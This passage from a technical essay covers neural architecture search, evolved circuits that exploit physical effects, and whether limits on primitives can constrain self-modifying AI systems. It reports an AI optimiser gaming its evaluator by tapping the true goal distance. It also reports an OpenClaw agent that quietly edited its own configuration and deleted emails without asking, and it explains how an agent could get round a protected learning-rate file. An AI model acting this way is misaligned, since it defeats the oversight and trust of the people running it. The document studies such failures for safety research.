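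The conventional phase significantly improved results on three of six tasks, each repeated ten times. Average error fell from 47.4% to 45.2% on Spherical, from 10.3% to 9.1% on CIFARTile and from 36.6% to 34.6% on Chesseract. The average got slightly worse on the other three. The Spherical result in the table above was among the best of its ten runs. Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model might plateau later.

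The alternatives that the language model writes restrict the search that follows. For example, on Darcy Flow, a task about fluids moving through porous material, three language models proposed a Fourier Neural Operator, a well-known design for such problems. Sonnet's alternatives for the central layers all mixed information between channels in the same way as the seed, and the search found no improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 included an alternative that handled each channel separately, and the search selected it and improved the network.

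As in the DARTS space, a good list of building blocks made the search method less important. Random search reached errors of 0.46% on Language and 11.3% on CIFARTile after 160 evaluations in the spaces the language model wrote, compared with 13.0% and 69.1% after 1,000 evaluations in einspace. Weaker language models sometimes failed to write a usable space, even when they could design a good seed.

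### Familiar patterns

The Fourier operators suggest that language models return to familiar designs. Yoshimura and colleagues criticize language-model designers in general for this, and they test a remedy called LLMasTool. It represents a network as a tree of modules, which an edit can replace, insert, delete or combine. An algorithm chooses the kind of edit and often its location, and the language model fills in the rest. Some instructions tell the model to propose the opposite of what it would normally produce.

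In one set of tests, each version of the system started from MobileNetV3, a compact network designed by humans, and produced 100 networks. Each network trained for only one pass through the ImageNet-100 images to save time.

| How the system produced new designs | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change to MobileNetV3 | 24.2% |
| Language model rewrites the code | 28.6% |
| Language model chooses an edit to the tree | 33.4% |
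| Language model chooses an edit, with ideas from papers | 35.0% |
| Algorithm sets the direction, language model fills in details | 36.2% |
| The same, plus repeating successful kinds of edit and learning which to favour | 40.8% |

Giving the language model less control produced better networks. Yoshimura and colleagues partly attribute the poor result for code to its "familiar architectural patterns". But rewriting a whole program also gives a model more chances to make mistakes, and the accuracies alone don't show how much each contributed. Their language model, Qwen3-8B, is also much smaller than the one used for Context-First DeltaNet, so leading models may design differently.

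Another test in the same work restricted LLMasTool's primitives. The system normally draws on more than 1,400 modules that a program extracted from public code. When it could use only MobileNetV3's modules and the basic ones in the PyTorch library, accuracy fell from 40.8% to 33.2%. People had already invented the missing modules, so LLMasTool's diversity came largely from a bigger fixed library, unlike systems whose libraries grow during a search.

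ASI-ARCH shows a similar pattern with stronger models. Xu and colleagues had a language model extract more than 5,000 mentions of components from the explanations of all 1,773 designs. The best 105 concentrated on gates and convolutions, while the others more often tried unusual ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. This count covers the components mentioned in the explanations, which may differ from those in the code. A broad category such as "gating" can also include a new kind of gate. And the conventional designs may have performed best because all candidates had to be small networks with standard training settings, where conventional designs work well.

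### Evidence of novelty

Some systems prompt the model to avoid familiar designs from the start. The prompts in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) require every proposal to include at least one fundamentally new structural principle and forbid minor variations of known models. Such instructions can change what a model proposes, but the model may label an idea as new only because it fails to recognise the source.

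*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) gives its system no seed architecture and no list of operations. The inputs, outputs, data and evaluator are fixed, but the system can change anything inside the network, as well as the loss function used to train it. One agent proposes an idea and another writes the code. The system keeps every design in a family tree and returns to the branches whose best designs score highest.

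For example, suppose the designs in family A score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, while all four in family B score 0.6. Family B has the higher average, but the top half of family A averages 0.85. The system would continue with family A because that family's failures matter less than its chance of producing another excellent design.

The resulting networks had errors of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, lower than the other search methods in the comparison. They also beat the best listed competitors on six medical image tasks. On CIFAR-10, the advantage over much narrower search spaces is small. Wan and colleagues' two random networks from a restricted DARTS space came within 0.25 percentage points, though they were trained with a different recipe.

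Starting without a seed is also a weak test of novelty, because the language model has already learned about published architectures and its first proposal could closely copy a famous network. High accuracy doesn't prove novelty either, because a known design with better settings can also set a record. Beating the best network in NAS-Bench-201 is stronger evidence. A network that clearly outperforms every entry under the same training procedure is unlikely to be in the benchmark, although it could still be a published design.

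Xu and colleagues tried to measure originality by having a language model trace each component of a design to its source. In the 105 best architectures, it attributed 48.6% of components to published research, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6% to the designing model's own ideas. In the remaining designs, the model's own ideas accounted for 10.4%. These percentages could overstate originality, because the designing model may have reproduced an idea from a paper outside the collection it was given, or understate it, because a new combination of known parts counts as entirely known.

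Before training a candidate, ASI-ARCH also compares the candidate's explanation with the most similar earlier ones and rejects apparent repeats. This saves computation, but it checks a design only against the system's own history, and differently worded explanations can lead to the same network. Comparing source code has a similar weakness, because code that looks different can compute the same function, and a tiny change to the code can completely alter a network's behaviour.

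The search records give more detail about how Context-First DeltaNet was designed. A reviewing agent checked each proposal against earlier research and the team's own results, and every proposal had to name the idea it built on. One agent based the vector memory on a published design. Other agents then changed what the vector represents, how strongly it responds to errors and when it learns. The design therefore combines a borrowed component with a rule for using it that the agents worked out through their own experiments.

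## How searches obtain operations that were not on the list

The agents that designed Context-First DeltaNet could write any operation their programming language allowed, but searches with a much shorter list can also use operations that nobody put on it. A search can combine permitted operations into a new one, store it and use it like a primitive. This leaves the closure unchanged but can make distant functions much easier to find. A search can also exploit the behaviour of the machine that runs the designs. AutoML-Zero's best program, for example, exploited the order in which the evaluator ran the program's parts. Such behaviour isn't on the list of primitives, so the resulting function may lie outside the closure.

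### Subroutines in genetic programming

John Koza measured the value of stored operations in the 1994 book *Genetic Programming II*. His *automatically defined functions* are subroutines that evolve with the main program that calls them. In one set of experiments, the programs had to compute even parity, which is true when an even number of inputs are true. The permitted operations were AND, OR, NAND and NOR, the same four that Langdon and Poli later sampled.

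A useful subroutine for this task is XNOR, which is true when its two inputs are equal:

XNOR(a, b) = (a AND b) OR (a NOR b).

Joining six inputs with five XNORs gives their even parity. Without subroutines, the program has to include both inputs of each XNOR twice, and the shortest program built this way has 79 symbols, counting operations and inputs. If XNOR is defined as a subroutine, the definition takes seven symbols and the main program 11, for a total of 18. For 12 inputs, the total is 319 symbols without the subroutine and 30 with it.

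Koza measured effort as the number of programs a search must test, across repeated runs, to have a 99% chance of finding a solution. If each run has a 20% chance of success, for example, the search needs 21 runs.

| Inputs | Effort without subroutines | Effort with subroutines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96,000 | 64,000 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 384,000 | 176,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6,528,000 | 464,000 | 14.1 |
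| 6 | 70,176,000 | 1,344,000 | 52.2 |

The advantage of subroutines grows quickly with the number of inputs. Koza found that they could increase the effort on very easy problems, since the search has more parts to get right and little repetition to avoid.

These subroutines add nothing to the closure, because replacing each call with the subroutine's contents gives an equivalent program. But they can make a program short enough to fit a size limit. If programs may have at most 50 symbols, the search can write six-input parity only with subroutines, which shorten it to 18 symbols. A subroutine that can call itself also introduces a loop, which can make a loop-free language more expressive.

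### DreamCoder's growing library

Koza's subroutines belonged to individual programs. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, collects new operations in a library and uses them on later tasks. It alternates between three activities:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try.
2. It rewrites the solutions to expose patterns they have in common, and adds a pattern to the library if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
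3. It trains the neural network on solved tasks and on problems it generates from its own library.

Suppose a pattern of 20 symbols occurs in ten programs. Writing it out each time takes 200 symbols. Defining it once and referring to it with a single symbol in each program takes 30, so the pattern is worth storing.

In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder a minimal language based on the 1959 version of Lisp, with operations for taking lists apart, putting them together, testing conditions, doing simple arithmetic and repeating a computation through recursion. DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks, which resembled exercises from an introductory programming course. It also built a library that included "fold", which combines the elements of a list one at a time, and "map", which applies an operation to every element. Functional programmers use both constantly. The experiment took about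 five days on 64 processors, or roughly 7,700 processor-hours.

Recursion was in the starting language, so these functions could be expressed from the beginning, but the library made them easier to find. In a separate experiment with a richer starting language, DreamCoder used its learned library to find a sorting program within ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search with the original operations would have taken more than 10⁷² years. That comparison leaves out the time spent building the library and uses the weakest possible alternative, but even a far better search would probably not close the gap.

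A library like this helps only when tasks share some structure. The search got the parts for the harder tasks by solving the easy ones, so removing "map" from a list may delay its use only until the search has solved a few tasks that need it.

### Design systems that write new primitives

A newer kind of system can add operations that are not compositions of the ones it started with. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) describes one that designs software for embodied agents, which act through a robot or a simulated body. Each design is a graph whose nodes handle jobs such as processing camera images, calling a language model or choosing an action. Wires carry data between the nodes, and some nodes share memory.

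The optimiser, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, can rewire the graph, change prompts and add or remove nodes. It can also define a new type of node. In the formal description, the node library for a candidate c is

N = N₀ ∪ N_Δ(c),

where N₀ is the starting library and N_Δ(c) contains the node types defined in the candidate's own files. Defining a type and placing a node of that type in the graph are separate operations.

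A new node type can expand what the search can express because each node type is a Python class, and Python is Turing complete. If the existing nodes could only add and average, positive inputs would always give positive outputs, just as the calculator with only plus and times keys could never get from even numbers to 7. Adding a node that subtracts would remove that limit, but storing a combination of the old nodes would not. The node list is therefore only a starting point, and the search is effectively limited by the operations Python provides and whatever the surrounding software lets it reach.

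Zhou and colleagues keep some restrictions. They freeze the simulator and the code that runs the graph, and a quick check rejects graphs whose wires connect incompatible types of data. But the check covers how nodes are connected, not what the Python code inside a new node computes.

So far, the measured gains have come from modest changes. Three search methods started from MapGPT, a published navigation system, and raised its success rate on unseen tasks from 39.4% to between 44.4% and 46.0%. Two of the three independently produced edits that make the agent tolerate small errors in measured height, and this kind of edit accounted for most of their improvement. The results are evidence that an open design space is useful, but they don't show that the gains required new node types.

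### Nonlinear computation in a linear network

In the embodied-agent system, people can read the new node's code, but when a search exploits the machine that runs a design, the written design may contain no sign of the extra operation.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Stacking such layers should achieve nothing, because

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

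which is another linear layer. Networks normally put a nonlinear function between the layers to avoid this. By the argument about closure, a list containing only linear layers should restrict a designer to linear functions, whatever the depth.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes how Jakob Foerster got around this restriction. Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest normal positive number, here called m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Many systems can also store smaller *denormal* numbers, but TensorFlow, the software Foerster used, turned these off for most operations, so any result between −m and m became zero.

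Ordinary rules of arithmetic fail at this scale. For example, 2.5m − 1.6m + m should equal 1.9m. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 0.9m, replaces it with zero and ends with m. If it combines the last two terms first, it gets −0.6m, replaces that with zero and ends with 2.5m.

Foerster used this gap as the missing nonlinear function. The network divided the values in its first hidden layer by 2¹²⁵, a mathematically linear operation that turns a value of 1 into 2m. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 therefore became zero, while values outside that range stayed nonzero. At the end, the network multiplied its output by 2¹²⁵, also a linear operation, to return it to a normal scale.

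The test was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units each.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with values near the gap | More than 99% | 96.7% |

The error on new images fell from 8% to 3.3%. The network trained by backpropagation serves as the linear baseline because its 92% accuracy is about what linear classifiers usually achieve on these digits. The two rows differ in training method as well as scale, but a better training method alone could not take a truly linear network this far beyond that accuracy.

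A later project relied on ordinary rounding instead of the gap around zero. *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) reports that a network can be trained with an activation function that is mathematically linear.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Physical devices offer many more behaviours of this kind. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic cells and wiring can be reconfigured by software. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10 × 10 corner of an FPGA to evolve a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each cell could compute a simple logic function and exchange signals with its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified the whole configuration.

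The task is easy with a clock to time the input, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, whereas the two tones have cycles of 0.1 and 1 millisecond, at least 20,000 times as long. Evolution still found a circuit whose output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values one by one and kept each change that did no harm. This left only 32 cells unfixed. Some of them had no path through wires and other cells to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit work worse. One had a particularly strong effect even though no neighbouring cell used its output.

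A cell with no path to the output can't affect it in a logic diagram, but in the chip every cell is a group of transistors that draws power and sits next to other cells. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis indicated that they fine-tuned delays in neighbouring signal paths. The basic timing mechanism remained unclear, although one possibility was parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small electric charges.

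Engineers normally follow rules that keep these effects from mattering. For instance, they use a clock so that every cell has time to settle at 0 or 1 before its output affects anything else. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the list of logic functions described only part of what the cells could do.

### An oscillator task that produced a radio

In Thompson's experiment, the chip supplied the unlisted behaviour, but in another experiment some of it came from elsewhere in the room. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The building blocks were ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, without the capacitor that conventional designs use to set the frequency.

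Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, each producing an oscillator with a frequency within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. They appeared to be picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to look like an oscillator's output.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The list contained neither, but the circuit board's tracks could act as an aerial, and an open switch provided the high-resistance input. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

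Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sensor in a comparable way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of iron solution and passed a current through it. Threads of metal grew between the electrodes and dissolved where little current flowed. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth. The device had no microphone, but in about half a day it learned to distinguish sounds at 50 Hz and 100 Hz.

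### Access to the machine

These searches could exploit only the effects that their tests included. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip. Foerster's evolution strategies changed the weights slightly, ran the network and measured the result, so the effects of the number format influenced the score. Backpropagation, by contrast, works from the network's formulas, which treat the arithmetic as exact.

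Simulation often removes such effects. The evolved oscillators failed to oscillate when Layzell simulated them, even with all the parasitic capacitance thought to be present. Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a genuinely new sensor in simulation is practically impossible, because the programmer must decide in advance which signals exist and how each component responds to them. They argue that such a sensor can evolve only in a physical device whose components have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of signal.

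The argument is persuasive for radio waves, but a simulator is a program and has its own quirks. Foerster's network ran entirely on a computer, and it used a quirk of the software that was supposed to do linear arithmetic.

### An evaluator that rewarded the effect

Besides access to unlisted operations, the search needed a score that rewarded partial progress. Thompson's earlier attempts, in which the evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, failed. The successful version measured the average output voltage during each tone and rewarded the difference. A circuit could then score slightly higher for a slight response to frequency, long before its output was a clean signal.

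Layzell had a similar problem with oscillators, since a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. The solution was to reward a strong output of any kind, even noise:

fitness = a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, k a constant, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The second term rewards a steady signal close to the target. The formula does not require the circuit to generate the signal itself, so an amplified radio signal could score well on both terms.

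The experimenters had anticipated one such signal, the 50 Hz hum of electrical equipment in Britain. Below 60 Hz, their evaluator therefore ignored the frequency and counted only the strength of the output. This kept the hum from passing as an oscillation but did not block signals from the computers. Thompson's evaluator likewise corrected for a shortcut he knew about, circuits that simply copied their input to their output.

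Zhou and colleagues encountered the same problem with language-model designers. In one search, the agent was supposed to navigate using its own observations, but the optimiser connected it to the evaluator's record of the true distance to the goal. The resulting design scored nine percentage points above the original on the tasks used in the search. The agent could now measure the exact distance to a destination it could not see, an operation that a robot in a real building would not have. The researchers excluded the design from their claims about usable agents.

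### Enough trials

Thompson's search needed many tests to find an effect that nobody had described. It tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, at five seconds per test, for a total of about 250,000 tests over two to three weeks. For the first few hundred generations, the best circuits did little more than copy their input.

The language-model optimiser found the distance signal far more quickly. It had 20 attempts after the initial design, and 11 of the designs it tried used the signal. The signal already existed as data in the surrounding software, so a model that can read code and write new connections didn't have to discover it by chance. Foerster's case required even less discovery, because a person who understood the number format chose the scale at which the network would work.

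### Transfer to other machines and conditions

A stored combination of permitted operations works wherever those operations work. XNOR built from AND, OR and NOR gives the same answers on any computer, and the "map" that DreamCoder built requires only DreamCoder's starting language. But a design that depends on an undocumented behaviour may stop working when that behaviour changes.

Foerster's weights would probably lose much of their advantage on a system that stores denormal numbers, since these fill most of the gap around zero. But they would be easy to move between computers with the same settings, because the gap comes from the number format rather than from manufacturing differences.

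Physical circuits had no such guarantee. When Thompson moved the best tone discriminator to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it performed worse on another chip of the same model. It worked perfectly only within the range of about 10 °C in which the population had evolved. Outside that range, its output began to flicker for one tone or the other.

Some of Layzell's successful oscillators were even more sensitive. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed their frequency by up to 30%. One group stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, although reloading the configuration restored them. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope used to observe them, which gave current a path to ground.

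More recent chips have the same problem. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes an evolved oscillator that produced no output on two of three other chips of the same model, and the wrong frequency on the third. This is partly because nominally identical chips differ. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz on four of them. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the evolved circuit's frequency by orders of magnitude until the output disappeared, but normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled.

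One effective remedy was to let evolution continue in the new setting. When Thompson moved the whole population to the new region of the chip, one of the other circuits was already within 0.1% of a perfect score. Evolution restored perfect performance in another 100 generations, while the original circuit had needed about 4,100. Recovery was quick because the population already contained variants that suited slightly different silicon.

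A broader remedy is to test every candidate under varied conditions, so that a circuit scores well only if it works in all of them. Thompson proposed using about ten chips from different production batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. According to Whitley and colleagues, this idea became a test rig called the Evolvatron. Thompson reported encouraging preliminary results in 1998, and in 2000 he and Layzell published an analysis of a circuit evolved to be robust.

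In 2022, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported a new tone discriminator evolved on a currently available FPGA, at more than 130 times the reconfiguration rate of earlier approaches. The search method therefore transferred to different hardware, even though individual circuits often did not.

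## When a limit on primitives can be relied on

Foerster's linear network and Thompson's tone discriminator got around their limits because the machines did not match the descriptions on which the limits depended. A limit can fail in other ways too. It is dependable if it meets five conditions:

1. Every permitted primitive has a certain property, and every composition rule preserves it.
2. The machine that runs the designs behaves as the proof assumes.
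3. Neither the search nor the finished designs can add primitives.
4. The surrounding system runs each design only in ways that the proof covers.
5. Someone has proved that nothing with the property can have the capability of concern.

The calculator that starts from even numbers and has only plus and times keys meets the first condition but can fail the others. If it has a two-digit display and shows 99 for anything larger, 50 + 50 gives 99, which is odd, because the machine's arithmetic differs from the proof's. A user who can program new keys could add one that halves. Another device could subtract 1 from each result and feed it back in.

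The fifth condition is easy to overlook. If users agree to write every number as its double, then 6 + 8 = 14 means 3 + 4 = 7, and the calculator can add any whole numbers even though it still displays only even ones.

A restricted search that fails these conditions may still never produce the capability. But a larger budget or a better-informed proposer could change that.

### Rice's theorem

If a designer allows every program in a universal language, no checker can perfectly identify the ones that compute something dangerous. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs in the language have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

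To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program doubles its input. For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles its input if A halts on i, and otherwise never reaches the doubling step. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether A halts on i, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which works for any such property.

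Checking how a program is written is much easier than checking what it computes. A simple scan can tell whether a program contains a multiplication instruction, but a program without one can still multiply by adding repeatedly. Rice's theorem still applies after instructions are removed, as long as the language remains universal, and subleq is universal with only one instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state, but even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that checking one computer this way would take a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking.

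The theorem allows checkers that sometimes return "don't know". It also allows a designer to accept only programs that come with a proof, though this means rejecting some harmless programs that lack one.

### Languages in which every program halts

Another option is to use a language that is not universal. In *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied a language with five instructions: copy a number, add 1, set a number to zero, start a loop and end a loop. Every program in it halts, because the value of a variable X when a loop starts fixes how many times the loop runs, even if the loop changes X. For example, if X starts at 3, a loop that adds 1 to X runs three times and leaves X at 6.

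These programs can still add, multiply, raise numbers to powers and find the xth prime. Meyer and Ritchie also proved an upper limit on running time that depends only on the inputs, the program's length and how deeply its loops are nested. But the limit can be enormous. For three levels of nesting, it comes from repeatedly applying a function that returns a tower of 2s as high as its input. This function gives 16 for an input of 3, 65,536 for 4, and a 19,729-digit number for 5.

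Guaranteed halting doesn't make every question decidable either. A loop program can simulate any other program for x steps and return 1 if that program has finished by then. The loop program always halts, but deciding whether it returns 1 for some x would mean deciding whether the other program ever halts. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) reports that a procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function if their loops are never nested, but that no procedure can do so for all programs with two levels of nesting.

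In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995), David Turner proposed a practical language in which every program halts. Each operation must return a result for every input, so 0/0 is 0, and a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input. Turner found that about 80% of the algorithms he ordinarily wrote already had the required form, though some, such as Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, were awkward to express. Programs meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems, need a separate type for endless streams of data.

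No such language can express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language. If it could, it could also express a program that takes another program's text, runs that program on that same text and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, this program would have to return a number one greater than itself. Turner points out that a slightly stronger language can contain the interpreter, and that this argument does not rule out a language expressing its own compiler.

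Requiring only that every program terminate rules out few practical capabilities, because a programmer can add a counter that falls by one at each step and ends the program at zero. As Turner explains, if the programmer can calculate an upper limit on an algorithm's steps, the counter can start there. At a billion steps per second, a counter that starts at 2⁸⁰ would last about 38 million years, and any program that finishes sooner gives the same answer as it would without the counter. A programmer can therefore still train a neural network for a million steps or run a language model for 100,000 tokens.

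### What bounded memory makes checkable

Limiting memory can make more questions decidable. If a machine has 1,000 states and no other memory, a checker can find out whether it ever accepts an input by following every transition from the starting state until no new states appear. Such a machine can compute parity for strings of any length, but it can't check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth.

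For neural networks, this kind of checking soon becomes impractical. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a procedure can decide if a transformer that accepts or rejects inputs will accept any input at all. This is the basic form of asking whether any input could trigger an unwanted output. No procedure can decide this question for all idealised networks, even when numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Fixed-precision arithmetic or a limit on input length makes the question decidable. With fixed precision, however, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, though checkers that work only for some networks remain possible.

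Melo and colleagues argue that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if input size is limited, because a checker could try every input. But a 300-bit input has 2^300 possible values, as many as a 300-bit memory has states, which is too many to try in practice. If inputs can be any length, the loop programs are a counterexample.

### Three restrictions compared

The conditions give different results for a circuit language, an architecture search and a self-editing agent.

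| Restriction | Ruled out | Slower or more expensive | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits with only AND and OR gates | NOT, XOR, parity and all other non-monotone functions | Some monotone functions, which need far more gates without NOT | Simple monotone functions, such as "at least two of these three inputs are true" |
| Architecture search with no attention layer on its list | The ready-made layer; exact recall of arbitrarily long inputs, if memory is also fixed | Finding facts in long texts; imitating attention with other parts | Parity, simple learning from examples in the prompt, and most standard test scores |
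| Language-model agent that may edit one module | Changes to other files, if the operating system blocks them | Improvements that would be simpler to make elsewhere | Anything the module can compute with its own data, time and memory |

Allowing only AND and OR gates is the most dependable of the three limits, because monotonicity, one of the five properties in Post's theorem, holds however the gates are wired. It holds even if an outer loop feeds outputs back as inputs, since the loop only combines more monotone functions. However, Éva Tardos proved in 1988 that some monotone functions with reasonably small ordinary circuits need exponentially large ones without NOT.

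A limit to AND and OR gates fails if the surrounding system supplies inverted inputs, because those gates alone can compute XOR from x, NOT x, y and NOT y. It also fails if the hardware doesn't confine the gates to their logical functions, as was the case with Thompson's chip.

Banning the attention layer removes one named component but doesn't guarantee any property shared by the remaining designs. A search with einspace's operations can rebuild attention, and training can make a gated recurrent network implement linear attention.

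Fixing the size of a network's memory is a better way to limit recall than restricting its primitives, because it limits recall whatever layers the network has. But even this limit can be avoided if an outer program gives the network the text again after the question, since the network can then look for one fact instead of storing them all.

Suppose an agent may edit only the file that defines a network's layers, while a protected file sets the learning rate for plain gradient descent. The agent can write each weight w as 3u and train u instead. The error is three times as sensitive to u as to w, so each step in u is three times as large as the step w would have taken. Any change in u changes w by three times as much, so w moves nine times as far as it would if trained directly. The agent has in effect multiplied the learning rate by nine without editing the protected file.

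If the module is ordinary program code, it may also be able to change other files when it runs. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites a report about OpenClaw, an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. Its users noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. A dependable restriction must therefore cover what the module can do when it runs, as well as what the agent can edit. It must also be enforced outside the model. The paper describes another incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted emails after the software that shortened its working memory had discarded an instruction to ask first.

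### Limiting what a self-modifying system can reach

Even a small module can represent a vast range of functions. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows why this affects whether a self-modifying system can still learn reliably from data. The paper measures the capacity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

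In one example, a classifier takes the sign of a polynomial in one variable, and the agent may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases the score. The classifier's VC dimension, the largest number of points it can fit however they are labeled, is one more than the degree. At degree 99, it can therefore fit any labels on 100 points, even random ones. Although each increase in degree raised the score, a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that the classifier will work on new data.

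Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains reliable for every data distribution if and only if the capacity of everything the agent can reach, taken as a whole, is limited. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a family that contains a single function has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can switch between all such families can fit anything. Their safeguard accepts an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and stays within a capacity limit based on the amount of data. The proof assumes a fixed data distribution, and it guarantees reliable learning, not the absence of dangerous capabilities.

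### Restriction as a safety measure

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces one version of self-improvement within fixed limits to a 2013 proposal by Nivel and colleagues, in which a system modifies itself within limits its designers impose. Researchers still disagree about how much such limits can achieve.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control in open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of working towards a fixed target. Designers set the starting conditions and incentives, but these may be so far removed from the eventual products that their effects are hard to predict. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes steer such a process. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest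 failed to control it and caused great ecological damage.

Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether constraints can make the products of open-ended search safe. They propose testing whether a search can find good solutions in desired categories without ever finding good solutions in forbidden ones. This would show whether incentives can keep a search away from designs it could still build from its primitives.

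Proponents of formally verified AI want designs whose safety people can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a model of the world, a precise safety specification, and a verifier to guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the verifier doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building systems from operations that provably preserve the desired property. They also suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default, though someone must first define "unacceptable" precisely enough for a program to test it.

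Such methods may exclude useful abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes turning parts of what an AI system has learned into formally verified code, and notes that this also reduces capability. The paper compares the system to a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognise their own mother.

A guarantee is also only as reliable as the model of the world behind it. A valid proof about the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit could still have been wrong about the physical chip. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that, where feasible, the world model overestimate the range of possible effects. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) adds monitoring during use, so that a system can switch to a safe state if events don't match the model.

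Sheth and colleagues propose looser constraints, such as keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe and limiting how much each new product may differ from the last. But a limit on each step does not by itself limit the total change. In Schuster's RNA sequences, for example, a series of small steps sometimes changed every letter.

Sheth and colleagues also consider the objection that constraints might not work, or might remove the benefits of open-ended search. They reply that they want early safety analysis and tighter limits where failures could be severe, not broad restrictions on development. Another objection is that open-ended methods can improve safety. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which uses ideas from open-ended search to generate data that can make models safer. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit, but argue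 that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.

Recent work on self-improving systems relies mainly on containment and review. *Hyperagents* (2026), whose agents can change their own improvement procedure, ran its experiments in isolated environments with detailed logs. It warns that such safeguards may become inadequate as systems grow more capable. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) argues that no set of tests can prove an unrestricted self-modifying system safe. It recommends giving each part only the permissions it needs and making changes reversible.

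Even a good gate for reviewing changes can fail if it has to make enough decisions. If it wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 unsafe proposals. If its error rate is instead 1%/n² on the nth proposal, the total chance stays below 1.7% however long the process runs. A gate could also keep the total chance low by rejecting everything, so *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) also requires it to keep accepting useful changes indefinitely. The paper proves that a gate can meet both requirements under some conditions but not under others.
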